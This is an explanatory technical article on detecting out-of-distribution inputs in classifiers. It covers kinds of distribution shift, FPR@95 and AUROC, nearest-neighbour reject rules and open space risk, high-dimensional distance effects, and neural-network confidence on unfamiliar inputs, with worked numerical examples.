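# Handling out-of-distribution inputs: when to flag them and when to learn new categories

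## What an out-of-distribution input is and what a system can do with it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, or belongs to a different category, than the examples a machine-learning model learned from. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source and belongs to one of the same categories. The difference matters most for classifiers, programs that assign every input to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, because an ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and labels it as a dish. In a car or a hospital, the same kind of error can hurt people. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits *A Baseline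 for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) with introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection", though statisticians were looking for outliers long before then.

### Five strange inputs

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs will label any input "cat" or "dog", even if it is a photograph of a hairless cat, a badly blurred photograph of an ordinary cat, a corrupted file that opens as coloured noise, or a photograph of a fox or an aeroplane. All five inputs are unlike most of the training photographs, but for different reasons.

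The hairless cat is a rare case, meaning a valid member of a known category that looks unlike most of that category's training examples. It is in-distribution because the training photographs could easily have included one, even if they didn't, and the correct label is on the list.

The correct label for the blurred cat is also on the list, but the pictures are now taken with a shaky hand or a worse camera. This is covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the correct label unchanged. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs X, while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels Y for a given input, stays the same. Its example pairs training photographs of dogs on grass with a test photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

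The fox is an example of semantic shift, a change of category, because it belongs to none of the classes on the list. Tamang and colleagues formally define this shift as a change in P(Y|X), whereas Yang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. Taken literally, a change in P(Y) also covers a week in which people upload more dog pictures than usual, which a system shouldn't flag. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, excludes such cases by requiring that the change introduce classes absent from the training data.

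The aeroplane is also a semantic shift, but a far more obvious one. Researchers call new-category inputs that closely resemble the known classes near-OOD, and those that plainly don't far-OOD. Papers draw the line between them differently. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) separates how an image looks from what it means. The blurred cat differs from the known classes only in appearance, the fox mainly in meaning, and the aeroplane in both. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, does roughly the same, and lets far-OOD data differ in style as well as category. Li and colleagues sort datasets by similarity of meaning alone. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes "adjacent" OOD inputs, which are even closer to the known classes than the fox is, such as a known face wearing an expression that was not among the training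 classes.

The last example, the corrupted file, doesn't fit these terms well. It is OOD in the broad sense, because the training photographs didn't come from a failing disk. But the picture shows nothing, so no category is missing from the list.

### Five things to do with them

When a system receives an out-of-distribution input, it can predict anyway, withhold the prediction and pass the input to a person, discard the input, store it as a new example of a known class, or create a new class for it.

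| Input | Kind | Response that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hairless cat | Rare case, ID | Have a person confirm the label, then store it as a cat |
| Blurred cat | Covariate shift | Predict "cat" anyway, unless a mistake would be costly |
| Corrupted file | Faulty input | Discard it and look for the fault |
| Fox | Semantic shift, near-OOD | Withhold, pass to a person, keep it in case more foxes arrive |
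| Aeroplane | Semantic shift, far-OOD | Withhold, then discard it if aeroplanes are no part of the job |

Choosing a response from the right-hand column requires knowing the middle one, which the system can't reliably determine when it has to decide. Withholding judgment is the safest first step, mainly because it can be reversed. If the system discards a hairless cat, it loses that example. Storing a fox as a dog is worse, because it makes the next fox look more like a dog. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes referring a case to a doctor when confidence in a diagnosis is low. It also describes a car that slows or stops in front of an object outside its training classes, where there may be no time to ask anybody. False alarms also use up people's limited attention.

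Suppression means discarding an atypical input, or withholding a prediction on it, without learning anything from it. This is enough for the corrupted file, but if the system suppresses the hairless cat, the classifier will be just as bad at hairless cats next year. With foxes, the system's owner must also decide whether to add a new class, and one fox isn't enough to settle that. In the cycle that Zhu and colleagues describe, the system rejects unknown inputs, collects them in a buffer, groups them into candidate classes, and extends the classifier only once a group has enough examples. Their medical example is a lung-disease model built before COVID-19, which shouldn't keep rejecting the new cases forever. Whether foxes should become a class depends on the owner's purpose, since a wildlife camera needs to recognize them and a pet-adoption site probably doesn't.

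### Generalising to the blurred cat, detecting the fox

The blurred cat and the fox call for opposite behaviour, so a single detector that catches everything unusual is not enough. The classifier should generalise to the blurred cat, which means labelling it correctly despite the blur, but refuse to label the fox. Tamang and colleagues express the goal as keeping two risks low together, one for each kind of shift.

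These goals can conflict. A score that reacts to any visual change will drop for both blurred images and images of foxes, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a detector can reject known-class inputs from a new setting. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) therefore addresses the joint task of correctly classifying ordinary and covariate-shifted members of the known classes while flagging both near- and far-OOD inputs. This is harder than the usual test. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, perform significantly worse under covariate shift.

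Accepting the blurred cat would not be correct in every application. Yang and colleagues define OOD detection more broadly, as looking for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For pet photographs, the fox is such an input. For medical images, they note, the operator may want predictions only on inputs exactly like the training data, and then an unfamiliar scanner is reason enough to reject an image. Someone therefore has to decide which changes the system must tolerate before anyone can judge whether a flag was a mistake.

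A classifier can also mistake the blurred cat for a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the detection of such errors on known classes misclassification detection, and treats it separately from OOD detection. Withholding the prediction may be the remedy in both cases, but the blurred cat, unlike the fox, has a correct label among the known classes.

### From an image to a decision

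In a neural-network classifier, the layers before the final one turn an image into a vector of numbers called features. The final layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_c is the logit of class c.

Suppose the fox gets a logit of 0.5 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog". The exponentials are about 1.65 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.82. Cat and dog receive all the probability because they are the only classes.

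To flag an input, the system computes a single number, called an OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested uses the largest softmax probability, which is 0.82 for this fox. With a threshold of 0.9 the system withholds its prediction, and with a threshold of 0.8 it labels the fox a dog. Here a high score means that the input resembles the training data. Some scores, such as distances, are low for inputs that resemble the training data, and changing their sign makes them follow the same convention.

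Papers mostly report results using two metrics, FPR@95 and AUROC. Here, "positive" means accepted as in-distribution (ID), so the true positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the system ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

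Here are ten made-up scores from an imaginary detector. (They can't be softmax maxima, which never fall below 0.5 with two classes.)

| Score | Input | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Tabby cat | ID |
| 0.95 | Labrador | ID |
| 0.93 | Fox | OOD |
| 0.91 | Siamese cat | ID |
| 0.84 | Poodle | ID |
| 0.70 | Wolf | OOD |
| 0.62 | Hairless cat | ID |
| 0.55 | Rabbit | OOD |
| 0.40 | Aeroplane | OOD |
| 0.15 | Teapot | OOD |

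FPR@95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs. Accepting four of the five gives only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62 to accept all five. The fox and the wolf also pass at that threshold, and since they are two of the five OOD inputs, FPR@95 is 40%. Without the hairless cat, the threshold could stay at 0.84, only the fox would pass, and FPR@95 would be 20%.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one ID input and one OOD input, in which the ID input scores higher. There are 25 such pairs here. The fox scores lower than two of the ID inputs, the wolf lower than four, and the rabbit, the aeroplane and the teapot lower than all five. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A tied pair would have counted as half, as *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on faulty test sets, explains.

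Treating ID as positive is an old convention, used in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and still in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers which cite one another switch between this convention and treating OOD as positive without saying so. With OOD as positive, FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs the system flags while catching 95% of the OOD ones. In the table, the system has to flag everything at 0.93 or below to catch the fox. That includes three of the five pets, so the same detector now has an FPR@95 of 60%. AUROC is 0.84 under either convention. Neither metric shows whether the system labels the tabby "cat", so accuracy on the known classes has to be measured separately.

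### Neighbouring problems and their names

Several research communities work on versions of this problem, and their terms overlap. Anomaly detection treats all normal inputs as one group and flags any input that departs from it, in appearance or in kind. Novelty detection looks only for new kinds and treats them as material to learn from, whereas anomaly detection tends to treat what it flags as a possible fault or fraud. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known classes and rejects those that fit none of them, so a system trained on cats and dogs should tell the two apart and reject a fox. OOD detection usually has the same task, and Yang and colleagues find that the two differ mostly in how researchers build their tests. Open-set work splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD work brings in a second dataset. *MultiOOD* (2024), a benchmark for video and other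 combined inputs, treats the terms as synonyms. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) explains that these methods stop at labelling an input "unknown", whereas category discovery uses labelled examples of known classes to help group unlabelled inputs into classes. In its "novel" form, every unlabelled input belongs to a new class, while in its "generalized" form the unlabelled inputs come from both known and new classes.

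Vision-language models don't fit this arrangement. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and it learned from a huge set of captioned images that surely included foxes, so "unlike the training data" no longer usefully describes a fox. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore define an OOD input as one that matches none of the class names the user supplied. They counted papers at the leading conferences and journals up to June 2024, found none on open-set recognition with such models, and merged that field into "hard" OOD detection. They also found little activity in novelty detection, partly because scores on its common single-class tests had already reached about 99%. The fields that remained active were OOD detection and the kind of anomaly detection that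 factories use to find defects. Paper counts reflect researchers' interest as much as the state of a problem, so a lack of new papers doesn't show that a problem is solved.

The other surveys regroup the methods more than the problems. Lu and colleagues group methods by whether the user can retrain the model, and put large pretrained models in a separate category. Li and colleagues sort CLIP-based detectors by whether they use outlier images and whether they use text describing the unknown.

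More recent work questions whether a list of categories can mark the boundary. *OODBench* (2026) argues that it can't for vision-language models, because their concepts are open-ended and outsiders usually can't inspect their training data. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a separate boundary for each model. They assigned each of 30,752 images one of 553 concept phrases and counted a concept as recognised when the similarity between image and phrase exceeded a threshold fitted to that model on 2,000 unrelated images. Across 37 models, the recognition rate ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. The criterion is strict, since a model could rank the right phrase above all the others and still fall short of the threshold, but the wide range suggests that what is foreign to one model may be familiar to another. For someone who needs to sort cats from dogs, the definition from Miyai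 and colleagues is more practical. Under that definition, the fox is out-of-distribution because the user never listed it, even if the model's training data contains many foxes.

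## What nearest-neighbour classifiers do with atypical inputs

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by finding the stored examples closest to it. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) copies the label of the single closest example. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) uses the most common label among the k closest. *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) analyses a version that breaks ties at random. These decisions can be worked out by hand, which makes it easy to see where they go wrong.

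Suppose a classifier has stored six examples, each with two coordinates. Class A has examples at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and class B has examples at (5,0), (6,0) and (5,1). For a new input at (40,3), the closest stored example is (6,0), at a distance of √(34² + 3²) ≈ 34.1. The next two are (5,1) and (5,0), at about 35.1 each, and the closest A example is 39.1 away. All three votes under 3-NN therefore go to B, although the input is 34 units from any stored example and the two classes are only 4 units apart. An input at (4000,3) would also get three votes for B, because the rule uses only the order of the distances and so assigns a class however large they are.

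The best-known guarantee for the method doesn't cover such inputs. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the error probability of 1-NN is at most twice the Bayes minimum, the lowest error any classifier could reach (Cover 1982, *This Week's Citation Classic*). The result assumes unlimited stored examples and inputs from the same distribution as those examples. Wilson's version of the proof shows why the second assumption matters. As the number of stored examples grows, the nearest one gets arbitrarily close to the input, provided that the training distribution puts some probability in every neighbourhood of that input. If neither A nor B ever produces anything near (40,3), adding examples won't bring a neighbour close to it.

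### Two reasons to withhold a label

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't recover the right label, for instance because the classes overlap near the input. Novelty rejection, also called distance rejection, applies when the input is too dissimilar to the training examples. In k-NN, ambiguity rejection means withholding the label when the neighbours disagree, and novelty rejection means withholding it when they are far away.

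An input at (2.8,0) lies between the classes. Its nearest example, 1.8 units away, belongs to A, but the next two, 2.2 and 2.4 units away, belong to B. So 1-NN assigns the input to A, while 3-NN assigns it to B by two votes to one. A system that requires a unanimous vote rejects this input but accepts one at (40,3). A system that rejects any input more than 2 units from its nearest example instead accepts (2.8,0) and rejects (40,3).

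The two kinds of rejection also have different remedies. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data doesn't help where the relationship between measurements and labels is uncertain. More data can help with novelty if it includes examples from the empty region. A distance check also doesn't need a prediction, so it can filter inputs before they reach any classifier.

A single distance limit has to suit every class, though, and one that fits a compact class would reject ordinary members of a widely scattered one. In *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) compared one global limit with separate limits for different regions, using classifiers that keep a few representative points instead of all the training data. Local limits helped the simple classifiers most and the advanced ones less. The tests were about rejecting likely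 mistakes, so they are stronger evidence for local limits in general than for using them to detect unknown classes.

### Comparing two distances

Mendes Júnior and colleagues (2017), in *Nearest neighbors distance ratio open-set classifier*, proposed replacing the absolute limit with a ratio of two distances. The system finds the nearest stored example, then the nearest example of any other class, and divides the distance to the first by the distance to the second. If the ratio is at or below a threshold between 0 and 1, the input gets the label of its nearest example. Otherwise, the system labels it "unknown".

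For (40,3) the ratio is 34.1/39.1 = 0.87, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects it. Suppose an input at (7,0) comes from a class that is not in the store. It lies 1 unit from B and 6 from A, which gives a ratio of 0.17, so the rule labels it B. The table also includes the ambiguous input and another distant one.

| Input | Nearest distance | 3-NN vote | Ratio | Unanimous vote required | Distance limit 2 | Ratio limit 0.8 |
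|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.8,0) | 1.8 | B, 2 to 1 | 0.82 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| (7,0) | 1.0 | B, 3 to 0 | 0.17 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| (20,0) | 14.0 | B, 3 to 0 | 0.74 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| (40,3) | 34.1 | B, 3 to 0 | 0.87 | Accept | Reject | Reject |

None of the rules rejects (7,0), and lowering the limits wouldn't fix this. The input is as close to (6,0) as (5,0) is, so a limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude genuine members of B. As with the fox among the dogs, only different coordinates could separate it from B.

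The ratio also doesn't distinguish between the two reasons for rejection. It is 0.82 for (2.8,0) and 0.87 for (40,3), although the first input needs somebody to choose between A and B and the second may need a new class. Fischer and colleagues describe a closely related quantity, (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest representative of the correct class and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest one of another class. They note that values near zero can mean either a class boundary or an outlier. Recording the raw distance alongside the ratio separates the two cases, because the distance is 1.8 for the first input and 34.1 for the second.

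The rule relies on only two stored examples, so one bad example can change its result. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) criticises it for this vulnerability to outliers. An input at (5.5,0.5), in the middle of class B, normally has a ratio of 0.16. If someone mistakenly stores an example at (6,1) with the label A, that example is exactly as close to the input as the nearest B example. The ratio then rises to 1, and the system labels an ordinary B input "unknown".

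### Open space risk

The difference between these rules is partly one of territory: how much of the space does each rule label, and how much of that lies near any data? Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this question into a quantity called open space risk. Let f(x) = 1 wherever the classifier assigns a given class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, meaning the region far from the training data that still gets the label, and let S be a large ball that contains O and all the training examples of the class. Then

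open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

In two dimensions, open space risk is the area labelled B that lies far from any B example, divided by the whole area labelled B. "Far" needs a definition, and Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as one of several possibilities. They balance this risk against ordinary training error, because a classifier that rejects every input has no open space risk but is useless.

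Suppose "near" means within 2 units of a B example, an area of about 20 square units. 1-NN assigns roughly half the plane to class B. Inside a disc of radius 100, that half is about 15,700 square units, so open space risk is 99.9%, and it approaches 100% as the disc grows. Voting among k neighbours changes the border between A and B, but the region assigned to B is still infinite. Ambiguity rejection doesn't make it finite either, because it removes only the area where neighbours disagree.

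A distance limit solves the problem directly, since every accepted input lies within a fixed distance of a stored example. The ratio rule also keeps the territory finite, which is less obvious. Let d be the distance from the input to its nearest example and D the distance from that example to the nearest example of another class. The input can't be further than d + D from that other class, so its ratio is at least d/(d + D). With a threshold T below 1, acceptance therefore requires

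d ≤ T·D/(1 − T).

For inputs on the horizontal axis to the right of (6,0), D is 5, and a threshold of 0.8 allows d to reach 20, so the system labels everything on that line as B up to (26,0). The whole B region is finite but covers around 400 square units, which still leaves an open space risk of about 95%. A threshold of 0.5 cuts the reach to 5 units. The reach also depends on D, so moving class A twice as far away doubles the reach and roughly quadruples the area of the B region, even though nothing about B has changed. An isolated class therefore gets the loosest boundary, which is hard to justify if unknown inputs can turn up anywhere.

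With other measures of similarity, the limit can disappear. Feng and Pasquali (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, considered measuring similarity by how often two inputs end in the same leaf of a random forest's decision trees. Some leaves cover unbounded regions, and all points in such a region can have the same similarity to the training examples, however far they are from those examples.

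### How the ratio rule performs

*Collective decision for open set recognition* cites a report by Mendes Júnior and colleagues that a threshold on the ratio worked better than one on the similarity scores themselves, but describes choosing the threshold as still a matter of trial and error. The 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* separately compared eight methods on printed letters, pen-written digits, and photographs of objects and of faces. It set thresholds without access to the real unknowns, by treating about a third of the known classes as unknown during tuning.

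The results use two measures, openness and the micro-F-measure. Scheirer and colleagues defined openness as 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)), where target classes are those the system should identify. It is zero when every test class is known. With 10 known letters and 16 unknown ones, it is 1 − √(20/36), or 25.5%. The micro-F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both pooled over the known classes. Accepting an unknown input lowers precision, and rejecting a known one lowers recall.

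The table shows this measure in percent, averaged over five random choices of known classes, first with no unknown classes and then at the highest openness tested. For comparison, it includes the 1-vs-set machine, which Scheirer and colleagues built by adding a second plane to a classifier that divides space with a single plane. This restricts a class to less than a half-space, but the region is still unbounded.

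| Data | Highest openness | Ratio rule | 1-vs-set machine | Best of the eight methods at that openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 25.5% | 83.1 → 65.0 | 81.5 → 42.1 | 86.2 |
| Digits | 18.4% | 98.6 → 90.1 | 97.2 → 61.3 | 98.4 |
| Objects | 18.4% | 79.6 → 66.2 | 89.6 → 57.7 | 96.5 |
| Faces | 35.5% | 81.8 → 67.2 | 88.0 → 34.4 | 86.6 |

The ratio rule lost between 8 and 18 points as unknown classes appeared, while the 1-vs-set machine lost between 32 and 54. That fits the argument about territory, although the methods differ in other ways too. The ratio rule is still far behind the best method on three of the four datasets. Its results on letters also varied widely with the choice of known classes, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points before any unknown letter appeared and 13.8 at the highest openness. The survey suggests that the rule may depend heavily on how the data are distributed,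 which seems right given the formula for the rule's reach.

Averaging over more neighbours makes the ratio steadier. Feng and Pasquali tested a version, proposed by Steyn and colleagues in 2023, that compares the average distance to the K nearest examples with the average distance to the K nearest examples outside the majority class. It then fits a distribution to the largest ratios in the training data and rejects an input whose ratio would be improbably large for a known class. On simulated data with three known clusters and four unknown ones, the 2017 rule detected 50.9% of the unknown points and the averaged version detected 77.5%, while accuracy on the known classes fell only from 98.6% to 96.6%. An ordinary random forest classified every known point correctly but detected none of the unknown ones. Seven tidy clusters in two dimensions are an easy test, so the ranking of the methods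 is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### One stored example of a rare class

The strange inputs so far have belonged to no stored class, but a rare stored class raises a different problem. If we add a seventh example at (3,8), the only one of class C, then an input at (4,8) is 1 unit from it and 7.1 from the next closest example. 1-NN therefore labels the input C, and the distance ratio of 0.14 supports that decision.

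With k = 5, the answer changes to B. The other four neighbours are three B examples and one A example, all between 7.1 and 8.2 units away, so B gets three votes and A and C get one each. A class with one stored example can never get more than one vote, however close the match. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its distance fixes this case, because C then scores 1.0 and the three B votes total about 0.39.

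But k = 1 has a drawback too. A lone example determines the label of every input that is closer to it than to any other example, so 1-NN also labels (3,1000) as C. If the label C was a typing error, all of those inputs will be mislabelled. A single example isn't enough to distinguish a rare class from a mistake.

Wilson's editing rule settles the matter against the lone example. It works in three steps:

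1. For each stored example, find its K nearest neighbours among the other stored examples.
2. Delete the example if its label disagrees with the majority of those neighbours. (The deletions happen together, after every example has had its check.)
3. Classify new inputs with 1-NN on the examples that remain.

The C example is the only one in its class, so none of its neighbours can vote for it. The rule deletes it for any value of K, even if it is clean and well separated. The classifier then assigns the input at (4,8) to B, whose nearest example is 7.1 units away. With K = 3, a tight group of three C examples would survive because each would have the other two among its nearest neighbours, but a pair could still be deleted.

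Wilson had good reasons for the rule. In three of his four test problems, the risk after editing was about halfway between that of k-NN and the Bayes minimum. In the fourth, which had two normally distributed classes that overlap slightly, editing with three neighbours brought the risk to within about 10% of the minimum. These results are for two classes with an unlimited supply of examples, so neither class could have only one example.

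Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the damage. Suppose a system makes errors on 1% of inputs, and one input in a thousand belongs to C. If editing makes the system fail on all inputs from C, the error rate rises to about 1.1%. Wilson calculated that it takes about 10,000 decisions to begin estimating a difference of that size and about 100,000 to draw a reliable conclusion. Measuring the effect on class C therefore requires testing that class separately.

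Peter Hart's 1968 condensing rule is instead meant to save storage. Fayed and Atiya (2009) explain that Hart looked for a consistent subset, one that correctly classifies all the remaining training data under 1-NN. His procedure goes through the training set, adds an example to the subset whenever the current subset misclassifies it, and repeats until a full pass adds nothing. Starting from (0,0), the procedure reduces the seven examples to three: (0,0), (5,0) and (3,8).

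Condensing always keeps the C example, because no subset without it could classify it correctly. It keeps mislabelled examples for the same reason. A point labelled B in the middle of class A has a different label from its neighbours, so editing would remove it, but condensing keeps it. Condensing can also increase the distance from an input to the nearest stored example. The input (7,0) was 1 unit from the nearest B example and is now 2 units away, although the input and the class are unchanged. A detector that uses distances therefore needs a new threshold after condensing.

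Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, studied learners that receive labelled examples one after another. One of their algorithms saves storage much as Hart's does, by keeping the examples that the current store gets wrong, so it also tends to keep noisy ones. Their remedy is to record how often each saved example would have given the right label to later inputs. The algorithm uses an example for classification only once its record is significantly better than the frequency of its class, and drops examples with a significantly poor record.

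This approach treats C more fairly than editing or condensing does. The comparison with class frequency sets a low threshold for a rare class, and a genuine C example can meet it once more C inputs arrive nearby. Until then, the example doesn't affect classification. Delaying the decision about an example is sensible if the system can wait and someone supplies correct labels for later inputs. Adding a class also requires only storing an example, with no retraining. Classifiers that keep one average per class share this advantage.

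### Why distances weaken in high dimensions

The examples above have two coordinates, but even an image of 8 × 8 pixels has 64. As the number of dimensions grows, distances between points become more alike relative to their size, an effect called distance concentration. If every coordinate of every point is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the typical distance between two points in d dimensions is about √(2d), while the spread of these distances stays near 1.

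| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Spread relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 1.0 | 0.7% |

With 1,000 stored examples in 100 dimensions, the nearest is typically about 11 units from an input and the farthest about 17, so an example can be the nearest without being close to the input.

Adding 100 coordinates of the same random noise to every point in the running example shows how this affects rejection. Each coordinate adds 2, on average, to a squared distance. The ordinary B input at (5.5,0.5) was 0.7 from its own class and 4.5 from A. Those distances are now typically √200.5 ≈ 14.2 and √220.5 ≈ 14.8, so its ratio rises from 0.16 to 0.95. The ratio for the distant input (40,3) barely changes, from 0.87 to 0.89. The ratio rule now ranks the ordinary B input as more atypical than the point 34 units away,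 so no threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

Raw distance works better here, at about 14.2 for the ordinary input and 36.9 for the distant one. But it fails to separate the new class at (7,0) from the ordinary input, because the new class is also about 14.2 away. The difference between those two distances is smaller than the random variation between individual points.

High dimensionality also produces hubs, stored examples that are among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. Each of n stored examples has a list of its k nearest neighbours among the others, so an example appears in k lists on average. In high dimensions these counts become skewed, and some examples appear in no list.

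The cause is how close a stored example lies to the centre of the data. In the 100-dimensional case, suppose two stored examples have squared distances from the centre of 72 and 128, two standard deviations below and above the average of 100. The more central one is closer to about 98% of random inputs. This advantage hardly matters in two dimensions when the examples are densely packed, because one of them lies right beside the input. In 100 dimensions no example is that close, so central examples are repeatedly the nearest neighbour.

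Hubs cause two problems for atypical inputs. An input from an unknown class is likely to receive the label of the nearest hub. If a rare class has only one example and that example is far from the centre, it may be the nearest neighbour of almost no inputs, so even 1-NN can miss a genuine match.

Independent noise in every coordinate is close to the worst case. In real data many coordinates vary together, so the points occupy far fewer effective dimensions than they have coordinates. Giving the useful coordinates more weight also helps. Feng and Pasquali derived such weights from a random forest and applied them to 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as unknown. Pixels that distinguish digits received more weight than pixels that most digits share. The weights improved recognition of the unknown digits and left accuracy on the known ones about the same.

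A neural network computes new coordinates for each input, the features its final layer uses to separate the classes. The distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example, measured in those features, is a widely used OOD score. How well the score works depends on the features, and training a network to tell cats from dogs does nothing to preserve the features that distinguish a fox from both.

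## What a neural network's confidence reveals about an unfamiliar input

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so the largest of K probabilities can't fall below 1/K, and nothing is left over for "none of these". Bendale and Boult wrote in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get uniformly low probabilities, the pattern that would make them easy to catch.

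*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its confidence, meaning the largest probability it gave to any class, averaged 0.95 on new photographs from those classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. Spreading the probability evenly over the ten classes would have given 0.10. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, so it carries some information, but it was still much too high to trust.

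### Why confidence can grow without limit

Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any input to such a network, multiplying all the input's numbers by a large enough factor brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The argument goes like this:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
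2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. An input that moves outwards from the origin therefore ends up in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the scale of the input, and softmax pushes the largest probability towards 1.

If the logits are a linear function of the input with no constant terms, multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the logits by ten. An input with logits (2,1,0) has a largest probability of 0.665. The enlarged input has logits (20,10,0) and a largest probability of 0.99995, although it resembles the predicted class no more closely. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fixed number before softmax, only increases how large the input must be to reach the same probability.

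Softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ × squared distance), one for each training example. Far from all the examples, these terms and therefore the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much that matters by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the enlarged pixel values back into the valid range, over 98% of the images still produced confidence above 95%. So an image with valid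 pixel values can also produce high confidence, at least if it is high-contrast noise.

Changing the training can help. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confidence on them and on the nearby images that made the network most confident. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise fell to about 0.10, but its confidence on photographs of other kinds of object, from CIFAR-100, stayed at 0.76. Lu and colleagues describe another remedy, LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training so that the network can't reduce its training error just by making the logits bigger.

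### Why confidence often falls instead

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar versions of the same material, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other customers. As the test data departed further from the training data, the outputs moved closer to one constant answer, usually near the best answer possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data.

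Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the features. Training aligns a layer's weights with a few directions that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that point partly in other directions, so less of the signal gets through each layer. The network's biases, which are constants added within its layers, then mostly determine the final output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases alone gave roughly the class frequencies.

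Some inputs did not follow this pattern. Digit images deliberately altered to fool the network produced larger features and more confident outputs. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, predictions moved towards the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages as the noise increased.

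This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns scaling up an input. Scaling preserves the input's direction and lets its size grow without limit, whereas blur or a change of style alters the content and keeps the pixels in their normal range. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited size. In both cases, confidence rises and falls with the size of the features. For example, if the logits are s × (2,1,0), the largest probability is 0.37 when s = 0.1, close to the one third of a uniform prediction. It rises to 0.665 when s = 1 and 0.99995 when s = 10.

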